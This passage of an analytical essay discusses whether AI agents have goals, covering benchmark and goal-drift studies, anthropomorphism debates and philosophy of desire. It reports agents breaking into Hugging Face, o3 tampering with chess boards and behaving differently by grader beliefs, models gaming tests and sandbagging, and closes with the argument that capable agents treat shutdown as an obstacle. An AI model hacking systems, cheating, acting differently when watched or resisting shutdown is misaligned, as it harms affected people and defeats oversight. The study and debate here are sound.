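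The score for each level is the number of actions a typical successful human takes divided by the number the model takes, squared. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 20, the model scores (10/20)², or 25%. The test stops a model at about five times the human number, so any level it finishes should earn at least about 4%. A total below 1% means the model finished hardly any levels. At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%, whereas people could solve every game.

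By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models.

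The gap in scores between harnesses is good evidence that part of an agent's competence lies outside its weights. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapted one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The adapted one also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long records. With the adapted harness, the model scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", which was higher than its score at maximum effort with the standard harness. According to The Decoder, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored just 7.8% in the official test because its reasoning was discarded after every action.

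GPT-6 Astra worked out both the rules and the aim. In the adapted harness, at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. In a separate test, where it could write and run code, it played a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It first wrote a program for finding its way, then added programs to handle combat, predict where the patrols would go, and check its predictions against the screen. It was pursuing an outcome that nobody had described to it, and it built the programs it needed as obstacles appeared.

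The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes this ability as goal-setting and says that the agent must decide what to target partly from "its own intrinsic drive". That overstates what the test measures. The prompt tells the agent to win, and every game has a fixed winning condition, so the agent discovers what its goal requires but doesn't choose the goal. ARC Prize describes the games' goals as closed-ended. An experimenter could test how much of the agent's pursuit of winning comes from the prompt by telling a model to explore for as long as possible without finishing a level. A model that finished one anyway would probably have learned in training to aim at completing games.

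### Persistence past obstacles

Everitt and colleagues tested persistence by asking models to build a tower of 15 blocks and making the tower collapse when it reached a certain height. The model could then give up or start again. Except for the Gemini models, those that scored higher on goal-directedness tended to build higher after the collapse. In another test, the researchers replaced one action in five with a random one and sometimes interrupted the work with irrelevant Wikipedia passages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash still used nearly all their ability.

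Repetition alone doesn't show persistence. Some of the weaker models got stuck measuring the same block over and over, apparently because each repetition in the text made another more likely. An agent that persists towards a goal should stop when further measurements no longer help.

An agent must also hold to its goal when people argue against it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund, with the goal of either maximising profit or minimising carbon emissions. The models then received news stories and emails from investors encouraging the opposite. A model that put 80% of the fund's money into stocks that fitted its goal when there was no pressure, and 60% under pressure, had a drift score of 0.2.

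When the prompt only stated the goal of maximising profit, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93, and two of the more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were above 0.9. When the prompt added that this was the one and only goal and that the model should completely ignore emissions, the drift nearly disappeared. The drift under the first prompt may therefore have come more from an unclear goal than from a weak one. A human manager told to seek profits might also compromise if her investors asked her to. Messages worked best when they appealed to aims the models had acquired in training, for example by arguing that a change would help pension funds.

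In a harder test, the agent was told to seek profit for a while to build up the fund, then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 rounds and more than 90,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Models more often failed by keeping polluting stocks they should have sold than by buying new ones.

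To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the original instruction was not the main problem. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's replies with random sentences, drift rose with the number of replies. The models apparently copied the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. Like a habit, the effect grows with repetition, but the repetition is in the context and the weights don't change.

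Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a firmer prompt. All the models except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, showed practically no drift over 30 rounds of pressure. But when they took over a fund after GPT-4o mini had drifted from its goal, many continued to drift. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently across the experiments. After a long phase with the other goal, most of the models recognised the correct goal and invested new money accordingly, but did not sell the fund's existing holdings. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar gap in games, where models can predict an opponent's next move and still fail to act on the prediction.

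The agent's own record thus helps set its goal, along with the prompt, the weights and the harness. This matters because agents often take over work from other agents. None of these models is among the leading ones of late 2026, and the improvement between the two studies suggests that newer models keep to their goals better.

### Scattered failures on long tasks

Hägele and colleagues asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by being "a hot mess". They had models attempt the same task at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

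error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the typical result is from the correct one, and variance is how much the results scatter. A model that always chose the same wrong answer would have bias but no variance. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks that included science questions, safety questions and real programming faults. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This held even between a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest. They conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a bad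 goal.

The result counts against the idea that every failure reveals a hidden aim. It is weaker evidence that the models lack goals, since an archer whose arrows scatter around the bullseye is still aiming at it. The share of error due to variance can also rise while a model improves. If the squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and the variance from 0.10 to 0.08, the total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but the variance share rises from 25% to 80%.

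The tasks also had clear correct answers, and the researchers believe that training on them had not rewarded anything substantially wrong. They say that where training has rewarded the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models become more capable. For example, a model that games its tests the same way every time would have high bias and low variance.

Averaging many answers to the same question reduced the scatter. An agent usually can't average its actions this way, because it can't undo a deleted file or a sent email. But it can check its work along the way, as the coding agent did when it reran the shop's tests. Hägele and colleagues expect other forms of error correction to help too. So an agent's coherence over a long task may depend heavily on how often its harness and training lead it to check the results.

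### Preferences across unrelated tasks

An agent's prompt changes with each task, so a goal that it carries from one task to the next would have to be in its weights or stored memory. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such goals in the choices of 23 models. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, swapping the order to cancel any bias toward the first option.

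They then gave each outcome *x* an average value, μ(*x*), and a spread, σ(*x*), chosen to fit the answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. If *x* is worth 1 more than *y* on average and each has a variance of 0.5, the model picks *x* with probability Φ(1), or about 84%.

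If a model's choices were random, no set of values would fit them well. About a quarter of groups of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of groups formed a cycle. The fitted values also predicted choices better in larger models. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-valued option more than 60% of the time.

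Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

A consistent ranking is not enough for a goal, because a model that ranks the parrot highly may do nothing to get one. Larger models also had more similar rankings, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. A system that had only learned how such outcomes usually rank in human writing could also give consistent answers.

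Several later studies asked whether a model's measured preferences affect its other behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) kept a writing task the same and varied only whether success would lead to an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake then rated the work. As the title indicates, the preferences did not act as incentives. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compared models' answers with their play in games. In their answers, the models seemed to care more about others and the environment, but in the games they favoured their own payoff more than those answers predicted.

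Questionnaires have further problems. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan (2025) tested whether surveys of models' cultural values give stable results, whether values on a few issues predict the rest, and whether prompts can reliably steer a model to a culture's views. She found significant limitations and warned that narrow experiments can give an incomplete picture. She did not test Mazeika and colleagues' method, but it also relies on answers to questions. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked models what they would do in various situations. A model's own answers predicted its behaviour less well (a score of 0.24) than other models' answers about themselves did (0.35). Models did behave in distinctive ways as agents, so the failure was in their descriptions of themselves.

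Choices are better evidence when they have consequences. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. The models preferred shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing items. They also favoured tasks whose ideal answers resembled their own free writing, and avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The preferences were stronger and more coherent in more capable models, and the training objectives did not explain many of them.

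*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied how 18 models performed 86 everyday tasks. Each model had a recognisable manner, even when the researchers built its profile from an entirely different set of tasks. When a user's requirements conflicted, most GPT and Claude models stated their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models more often did not. These dispositions belong to the weights and appear in many unrelated tasks. But stating assumptions is a way of working rather than a goal, and avoiding tedium may be only a tendency that each dull task triggers anew.

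The late snapshot of o3 that followed its beliefs about the grader comes closer to carrying a goal across tasks, though only in a few settings. A stronger test would give an agent many unrelated jobs, each with a different opportunity to bring about the same outcome that no prompt mentions. The experimenter would check whether the agent took those opportunities by whatever means each job allowed, and whether it stopped once it learned that the outcome had already occurred.

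## Whether talk of AI goals is anthropomorphism

Researchers who test agents write freely about what a model wants or prefers. Journalists who follow the Associated Press Stylebook, a standard guide to American news writing, have to avoid such language. In September 2026 its editors posted a reminder on X that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and warned writers against anthropomorphism, or ascribing human traits to animals or objects.

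Several people in the AI industry objected, as Landymore reported in *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown* (2026). Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, replied that AIs clearly think and understand. He argued that if a definition of thinking excludes something that can solve a Millennium Problem (one of seven famous problems in mathematics), the definition is at fault. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, noted that an AP film review could describe Optimus Prime, a robot in the *Transformers* films, as mourning and loving. "We routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment," he wrote.

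Shevlin is right about ordinary speech, but Optimus Prime is a weak example. Nobody finishes a film review believing that Optimus Prime exists, whereas readers of a news story may well form false beliefs about a product they use. Dean Ball's argument is about thinking, and it extends to wanting only in the functional sense. A program that searches for a proof drops approaches that fail, so it selects its steps by where they lead, but this is not evidence either way about whether it feels anything.

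The editors' sentence makes four claims, and some are safer than others. The claim that AI systems don't feel depends on the science of consciousness, which isn't settled. The claim that they don't want is false of a chess program if "want" is meant functionally. It also conflicts with Gowers's use of the word, which leaves out felt urges.

The practical advice doesn't depend on any of the four claims. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, the AP wants journalists to explain what a system does, how well it performs, who built it and whom it could affect. Meir's *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* describes earlier guidance that journalists should remember that people with their own biases and aims build these systems. A journalist could follow all of this advice and still write that an agent was trying to pass a test.

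### The words for the Hugging Face incident

The editors joined an argument that was almost a month old. On 29 August the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account for general readers of how agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July. He called successive groups of agents "civilizations" and, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026), nicknamed individual agents after figures from ancient Macedonia and Rome. In his account, the agents "felt" time passing, "wanted" things and became "giddy with excitement".

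Hurley (2026), in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, described the reaction. Anil Seth, a consciousness researcher at the University of Sussex, called Patel's account "dangerously misleading" because of its language. He did not dispute that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things, and he thought the incident showed that testing needed to improve massively. Sriram Krishnan wrote that the agents have no more desires than a CPU thread, one of the streams of instructions that a processor runs. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, asked safety researchers to stop using words like "suicide" and "self-sacrificing" for agents that shut down.

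Shevlin, who also works at Google DeepMind, warned of "insufficient anthropomorphism". He wrote that models act in many humanlike ways and that people who think of them only as tools will take them to be more inert, passive and stupid than they are. An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon went further and recommended picturing "guys living in computers", which he thought would prepare people for the future better than the alternative. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls the technology a tool. The commentator Jon Stokes had suggested that Google employees see AI as a fairly normal technology while Anthropic employees humanise it, but Hurley found that where people worked did not predict their views.

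Hurley sorts the critics' reasons into three complaints: that describing AI in human terms overstates the evidence, diverts responsibility from companies, and encourages the public to grant AI systems a moral standing they haven't earned. Someone can accept any one of these and reject the others.

### Whether the words outrun the evidence

The philosopher Raphaël Millière proposes that an anthropomorphic description is justified if it compresses a system's behaviour and yields testable predictions. This test resembles Dennett's requirement that the intentional stance predict better than a simpler description, but Millière's applies to one word at a time.

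The agent that repaired the delivery dates for an online shop ran a long list of commands, which we can sum up by saying "it is trying to get the tests to pass." This description also lets us predict that the agent will run the tests again after each change and look for another cause if they still fail, and anyone can check both predictions in the agent's record. The description "it is giddy with excitement" sums up little more than a few exclamation marks, and it seems to let us predict only more exclamation marks.

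"Self-sacrifice" implies a prediction that can be checked. An agent that sacrifices itself for others should keep running when nobody else would gain from its stopping. An experimenter could test this by rerunning the episode without the other agents. Until somebody does, the evidence supports only "the agent stopped", and Kasirzadeh is right to object to the stronger word. Krishnan's comparison of the agent to a CPU thread is less convincing. A thread carries out whatever instruction comes next, whereas the shop's agent changes its commands when they don't work. The agent does run on CPU threads, but this is no more relevant than the fact that a dog is made of cells.

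Seth's complaint therefore holds for "giddy" and "felt", and probably for "civilization", but much less for "wanted". Anika Collier Navaroli's column in Columbia Journalism Review inadvertently shows the same thing. She compares agents with a child in her family who worked out a hotel's Wi-Fi password to play a game. She says nobody would call this going rogue, because it took only pattern recognition and "a ton of motivation". This is a good argument against "rogue", but the child in her example wanted something and found a way to get it.

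Retelling can also make the evidence seem stronger than it was. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter examines a story the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on American television in 2024. In his version, OpenAI's GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. It went to Taskrabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, and pretended to have poor eyesight to get a worker to solve the puzzle. Gefter calls the story "wildly misleading".

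*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) reports that a researcher suggested using Taskrabbit and, because GPT-4 couldn't browse the web, also used the site on the model's behalf. Retellings of the story leave out both facts. The story therefore gives no evidence that the model came up with the plan to hire someone. It still shows that the model could write a plausible lie, but whether the lie served an aim of the model's own depends on what the researchers had asked it to do.

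### The lesson of the talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute argue more broadly that research on AI scheming repeats methodological mistakes that psychologists made in the 1960s and 1970s, when they tried to teach apes human language. Scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that the developers don't share.

The ape language research began well. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which looked like a new phrase built from known words. But the Gardners and others mostly recorded their animals' most impressive moments and didn't work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

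Herbert Terrace, who had hoped for success with a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky, recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence" had sixteen signs, nearly all of them repeated requests for an orange. Terrace concluded that the apes may have learned only that making many signs brought food sooner. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by stamping a hoof, had fooled people in a similar way, using his trainer's breathing as a cue to stop.

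Summerfield and colleagues find four comparable faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation. In a well-known study of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, and the models did. The result could mean that models can conceal their abilities, but it could equally mean that they follow instructions. In another study, models played chess against a strong program and sometimes tampered with the game. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which Summerfield and colleagues accept as evidence of cheating. But the study also counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, when they might just have been bad moves.

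They also think that a sinister setting makes some results look worse than they are. Many experiments give a model two conflicting goals in a frightening scenario and report that it sometimes follows the wrong one. A model could instead be told to recommend one dessert, learn that another is better, and waver between them. That result would have the same form, but nobody would call it a threat to humanity.

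These criticisms are strong against the studies they name, but they don't show that models lack goals. Summerfield and colleagues say that future models might scheme, and they give reasons to expect it, including badly specified rewards and the many human schemes that models read about in training. They also accept that agents already form goals nobody gave them, as when a coding agent decides to download a software library it needs.

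Some later experiments include the controls that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. Højmark and colleagues, for instance, compared two copies of o3 with opposite beliefs about the grader. If the model were only making mistakes, both copies should have made them about equally often, but one broke its promise to be honest far more often than the other. The description "the model acts on its beliefs about the grader" summarizes these results well, and it predicted them in advance.

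Summerfield and colleagues also object to a study that described models as knowing when someone is evaluating them, because the models could tell test conversations from real ones. They reply that a network can learn to sort photographs into indoor and outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. The comparison is fair to that study. But when peralice told Claude Fable 5.2 that its environment measured agents' behaviour, the model took far fewer shortcuts, so information about its own situation changed what it did. However, the model had read this information in its instructions and had not worked it out for itself.

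Animal researchers have also made the opposite mistake. According to Asterisk's *Are We Smart Enough to Know How Smart AIs Are?*, for much of the twentieth century behaviourists studied lever-pressing while naturalists attributed complex behaviour to instinct. Neither group explained animals' behaviour in terms of beliefs or intentions, partly for fear of anthropomorphism. Later researchers found complex cognition in apes, then crows and parrots, and more recently in octopuses and honeybees. Terrace's recordings refuted a claim about grammar but gave no reason to doubt that Nim wanted the orange.

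Shevlin's warning matters most when someone decides what an agent may do. A manager who thinks of an agent as a tool may ask it to free up space in shared storage without considering how it might do so. A manager who asks what the agent will try is more likely to protect other teams' files before assigning the task.

### Whether talk of goals shifts the blame

The complaint about responsibility has the most supporters. Matthew Kenney, whose post prompted Shevlin's warning, argued that OpenAI built a system that hacked Hugging Face, and that anthropomorphism shifts the blame from the company to some abstract entity. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, thinks OpenAI encouraged the humanlike framing of the incident.

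The linguist Emily Bender and her co-author Nanna Inie argue in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026) that words that attribute agency to a machine often hide the interests and goals of people. They suggest replacing "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT", "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", and "goal" with "success condition".

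Their advice about students is good, because it names the people who acted. But replacing "goal" with "success condition" loses an important distinction. In CoinRun, the success condition was collecting the coin, but the agent went to the end of the level instead. We need one term for what the designers rewarded and another for what the system tends to bring about. If "success condition" means both, we can't say that the two differed, and that mismatch is the kind of fault critics would most want to hold a developer responsible for.

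Saying that something has wants doesn't usually excuse its owner. If a farmer's dog chases a neighbour's sheep, the farmer can't avoid paying for the damage by explaining that the dog wanted to chase them. The neighbour will ask why he let it off the lead if he knew that. Similarly, a company that knows its agents will go to great lengths to finish a task has a stronger duty to restrict its product than a company that sells calculators.

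Readers might still blame the company less when a headline says that an AI "went rogue". An experimenter could test this by giving two groups the same story in different words and asking who was at fault. Even if the critics are right, a writer can correct for this by adding a sentence about who built the system, who set it to work and who gave it access. The AP's advice already asks for most of this information.

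Eryk Salvaggio takes a more moderate view in *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’* (2026). He often finds it useful to ask what a model is trying to do, but he objects to people who treat this as the only explanation worth having. He says they should also take the design stance and ask what the designers were trying to get the model to do. He thinks companies gain from leaving that question out, because doing so moves accountability to the machine and steers regulators towards the product instead of the firm. He also criticises people who use only the design stance, since text that opens applications or runs code affects the world whether or not there is any intent behind it.

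The two stances work best together. Someone using only the design stance would have wrongly predicted that the CoinRun agent would go for the coin. Someone using only the intentional stance couldn't explain why some companies' models game their tests far more often than other companies' models do, a difference that probably comes from their training. Salvaggio is less convincing when he says that AI systems are "grown, not built" only because people refuse to design them. Engineers train networks because nobody knows how to write the weights by hand. But they chose that method and chose to release the results, so his point about accountability stands.

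The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. He argues that AI companies have set the terms of debate by drawing on old stories about intelligent machines, and that the way to answer them is to challenge this framing rather than the probabilities. Journalists should question people who have so much at stake. But the vocabulary of machine goals is older than the industry. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow applied it to torpedoes in 1943, and Wiener used it in 1960 to warn people against the machines he had helped to inspire. Industry leaders also disagree about it now, since Altman and Suleyman both resist humanlike descriptions. A word's origin is a reason to check it, and Millière's test is one way to do so.

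### Whether wanting brings moral standing

Some people worry that words like "want" will lead the public to grant machines moral standing, and some philosophers do take roughly that step. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that some existing AI systems may have wellbeing, meaning that things can go better or worse for them in a way that matters morally. On one popular theory, a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies one's desires. If an AI agent has desires, the theory implies that its life can go well or badly, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this could be true even if the agent is not conscious.

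The philosopher Chris Heathwood offers a way to resist that conclusion by distinguishing being disposed to pursue something from being genuinely attracted to it. He thinks only the second kind of desire bears on wellbeing. In an example from Warren Quinn, a man is in a strange state that makes him turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't enjoy the music or care about the news. Turning on radios does him no good, however reliably he does it.

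A machine with only a functional want might be like the man with the radios. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that we could understand genuine attraction as a disposition that comes from reasoning towards one's basic goals rather than from compulsion or habit. A language agent might meet that condition, but so might a chess program, and hardly anyone thinks a chess program is worse off when it loses. Either the chess program has a tiny amount of wellbeing, or genuine attraction requires something more, and the obvious candidate is feeling.

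So saying that a machine has functional wants doesn't commit anyone to giving it moral standing without a further premise about what makes a life go well. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) describes systems as agents to the extent that they adapt their actions as if they had beliefs and goals, and treats personhood as a separate question. The critics are right that readers who see only the word "want" may not separate functional wants from moral standing, but a writer can do it for them by saying which sense is meant, as Gowers does. Banning the word would also make it harder to say that a machine had interests that mattered, if one ever did.

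### What it takes to want something

All three complaints rest on the assumption that real wanting requires feeling, or perhaps life. Philosophers have proposed several theories of desire, which have different implications for whether machines can want things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes the main ones.

| Theory | To want something is | Verdict on machines |
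|---|---|---|
| Action | to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about | The robot with the key wants to be in the laboratory, provided that its table of actions counts as a set of beliefs |
| Pleasure | to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened | No machine wants anything unless it can feel |
| Goodness | to believe that it is good, or for it to seem good | Unclear, since it is hard to say what would count as a machine finding something good |
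| Attention | to have one's attention keep returning to reasons for it | Possible, since an agent's goals can affect what it attends to |
| Reward-based learning | to use representations of it to drive learning from rewards | Possible during training, doubtful once the weights stay fixed |
| Holistic | to have enough of the usual marks of desire | Depends on how many marks are enough |

The entry's definitions say what it takes for "an organism" to desire something, but being alive plays no part in any of them. A critic like Andreessen has to add being alive as a condition and defend it. Plants are alive, and few people think a plant wants anything, so life can't be sufficient for wanting.

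Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, names three main theories that treat desire as part of the natural world, based on action, pleasure and reward-based learning. Schroeder calls the action-based theory the most widely held. In its simplest form, to want something is to be disposed to bring it about. This counts too many things as wants, since a woman who tends to stutter doesn't want to stutter. The theory is usually repaired by requiring that the disposition depend on beliefs about what will work. The CoinRun agent may be like the stutterer, since nobody has shown that it runs to the right because of where that leads, but the robot fetches the key only while its table lists the key as useful.

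Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give an example with a language model. Researchers filled a simulated town called Smallville with agents, each with a written description of its job, relationships and goals. One agent's description included planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do and worked their answers into its plans. Little besides the party connects these conversations. The goal is also written as a sentence in the agent's files, and it affects what the agent does. On the action-based theory, and on theories that identify a desire with a representation that moves one to act, the agent wanted to hold the party.

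*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) reaches a similar view by defining desires as representations of a target state or rankings of such states. It also notes the objection that a language model may answer different users inconsistently and merely recombine text. But a model with no steady goal across conversations might still have one within a single job, as the party planner did.

The philosopher Galen Strawson defends the pleasure-based theory, the one that would support the AP's sentence. He argues that having a desire about anything requires consciousness, and that pleasure and displeasure are the conscious states most closely linked to desire. He also imagines creatures that can't act at all but feel pleased by some things and displeased by others. It seems natural to say that they want the things that would please them.

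The imaginary creatures may show that something can want without being able to act, but they don't show that nothing can want without feeling, which the case against machines depends on. Other philosophers object that pleasure normally comes from getting what we want, so it is an effect of desire and can't be the desire itself. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini add that someone might be moved by duty without taking any pleasure in it. They also think that if we met an advanced alien species, we could tell that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. Strawson can reply that in crediting the aliens with beliefs and desires we would already be assuming they were conscious, so the example doesn't settle much.

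Timothy Schroeder's own theory seems at first to support the idea that machines could have desires. He argues that the brain's reward system is the common cause of the actions, pleasures and thoughts that we associate with desire, and that its job is to drive a kind of unconscious learning. On this view, to want something is to use representations of it as a signal for that learning. Something could then have desires without being able to move or feel, which many people find hard to accept.

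The theory gives an odd result for CoinRun. The training program detected the coin and turned it into a learning signal, so if anything wanted coins, it was the program and the network together. The finished network no longer learned, so by this theory it wanted nothing, although it still ran skilfully to the end of each level. This result doesn't help anyone predict what the network will do next. The theory may be right about people, who never stop learning, and still be a poor guide to machines that finish learning before they are put to use.

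### Wanting without liking

Experiments on rats bear on the pleasure-based theory because they show how far wanting can be separated from pleasure in animals. By the 1980s, scientists knew that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, was central to reward. According to *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, the dominant view was that dopamine produced the pleasure of food, sex and drugs. If that were true, an animal without dopamine should stop enjoying its food.

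Rats show on their faces whether they like a taste. They lick their lips at sugar, and they gape and shake their heads at something bitter. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge could therefore test whether an animal can like something without wanting it. He and his colleagues destroyed nearly all the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats no longer ate on their own, but their faces still reacted to sugar in their mouths as they always had. The rats seemed to still like sugar but no longer want it.

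*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes a few tiny "hotspots" in the brain, each about a cubic millimetre in a rat, where injecting an opioid drug can double or triple the signs of liking food. Dopamine never has this effect. When experimenters inject the same opioids just outside a hotspot, the rat seeks food more eagerly but shows no more signs of liking it, and sometimes fewer. Berridge puts "wanting" and "liking" in quotation marks when he means these brain processes, which may happen with or without any feeling.

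In one of his experiments, a metal lever came out of the wall, and then a tube delivered water three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. The rats hated it and soon shrank from the lever. Drugs then made their bodies lose sodium overnight, which had never happened to them before. When the lever next appeared, they jumped on it, nibbled it and licked it before they had tasted the salt water again. Every taste of it they could remember had been disgusting, so they can't have been going after a remembered pleasure.

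People sometimes want things without feeling pleasure, too. In one study that Berridge cites, cocaine addicts worked for infusions of the drug at doses too low for them to notice any effect, and chose these infusions over salt water. In another, researchers flashed smiling faces at thirsty volunteers too briefly for them to notice. The volunteers reported no change in mood, but then poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and offered more money for it, than people shown neutral faces.

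*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes the split between wanting and liking as only apparent. It presents the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory that the same reward gives an animal something to work for and produces an emotion when the animal receives it. It also describes Berridge's "wanting" as learned approach to rewards, which differs from goal-directed action. Berridge himself distinguishes "wanting", which cues trigger in bursts, from deliberate wanting, which rests on expectations about what an action will bring. His experiments on rats therefore provide more evidence about craving than about planning.

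The studies of rats and people also can't show that a thing with no feelings could want something, since rats and people very probably do feel. But the studies do count against the pleasure-based theory. If an animal can seek what it has never enjoyed, and stop seeking what it still enjoys, then pleasure isn't what makes it seek. A defender of the theory can still say that wanting requires some other feeling, such as an urge. The cocaine study counts somewhat against this too, though the volunteers may have felt urges that nobody asked them about.

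### If machines feel nothing

Even if the AP's editors are right about feeling, and no machine has ever felt anything, the robot would still fetch the key, because its search compares numbers of steps and doesn't use feelings. The boat in CoastRunners would still circle the lagoon, and the late snapshot of o3 would still have followed its beliefs about the grader. Experimenters established all of this without knowing whether the machines felt anything, so learning that they don't wouldn't change the results.

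If a machine had no feelings, claims about it that depend on feeling would be false. An agent whose task failed would not be frustrated, whatever it wrote, and nobody would need to console it. In 2018 Berridge expected that programs would soon talk convincingly about enjoying sunsets. On theories that tie wellbeing to pleasure and pain, nothing people did to a machine without feelings could harm it.

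We would also have to give up predictions about behaviour that we make by imagining ourselves in the machine's place. A person who had to measure the same wooden block fifty times would get bored and stop, but some weaker language models measured one block over and over. An employee who planned to delete a colleague's work might hold back out of shame. If a machine has no shame, something else has to stop it, such as its training or a lack of permissions.

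That weakens several critics' argument that machines aren't dangerous because they have no feelings. Cashmore's version works against the fear that a machine will hate people, but not against Wiener's war-game machine, which could lose the country without hating anyone.

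## Whether capable agents will seek survival, resources or power

Wiener's war-game machine would be dangerous because people had let it help decide when to launch their missiles. Many people who warn about advanced AI go further and argue that an agent pursuing any task will also come to seek survival, resources and control over people. One argument for this is based on what long tasks require of an agent, and another on what almost any goal requires.

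### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, made the argument from long tasks in 2023. Critics were saying that language models didn't seem to want much. Soares answered that the models were also bad at long projects, and that these were more or less the same fact. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Long tasks in the real world run into obstacles that nobody can list in advance.
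2. A system that reliably finishes such tasks must keep returning to its target after each obstacle.
3. A system that keeps returning to a target wants it, in the behavioural sense.
4. So systems that become good at long tasks will want things.
5. What they want need not be what their makers trained them on or asked for.
6. For such a system, a person who tries to switch it off is one more obstacle.

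The first four lines are close to a definition, and Soares called the connection almost tautological. The danger comes from the last two. For line 5 he used the example of evolution, as Turner does, and pointed out that people's invention of birth control showed they had never been aiming at descendants as such.

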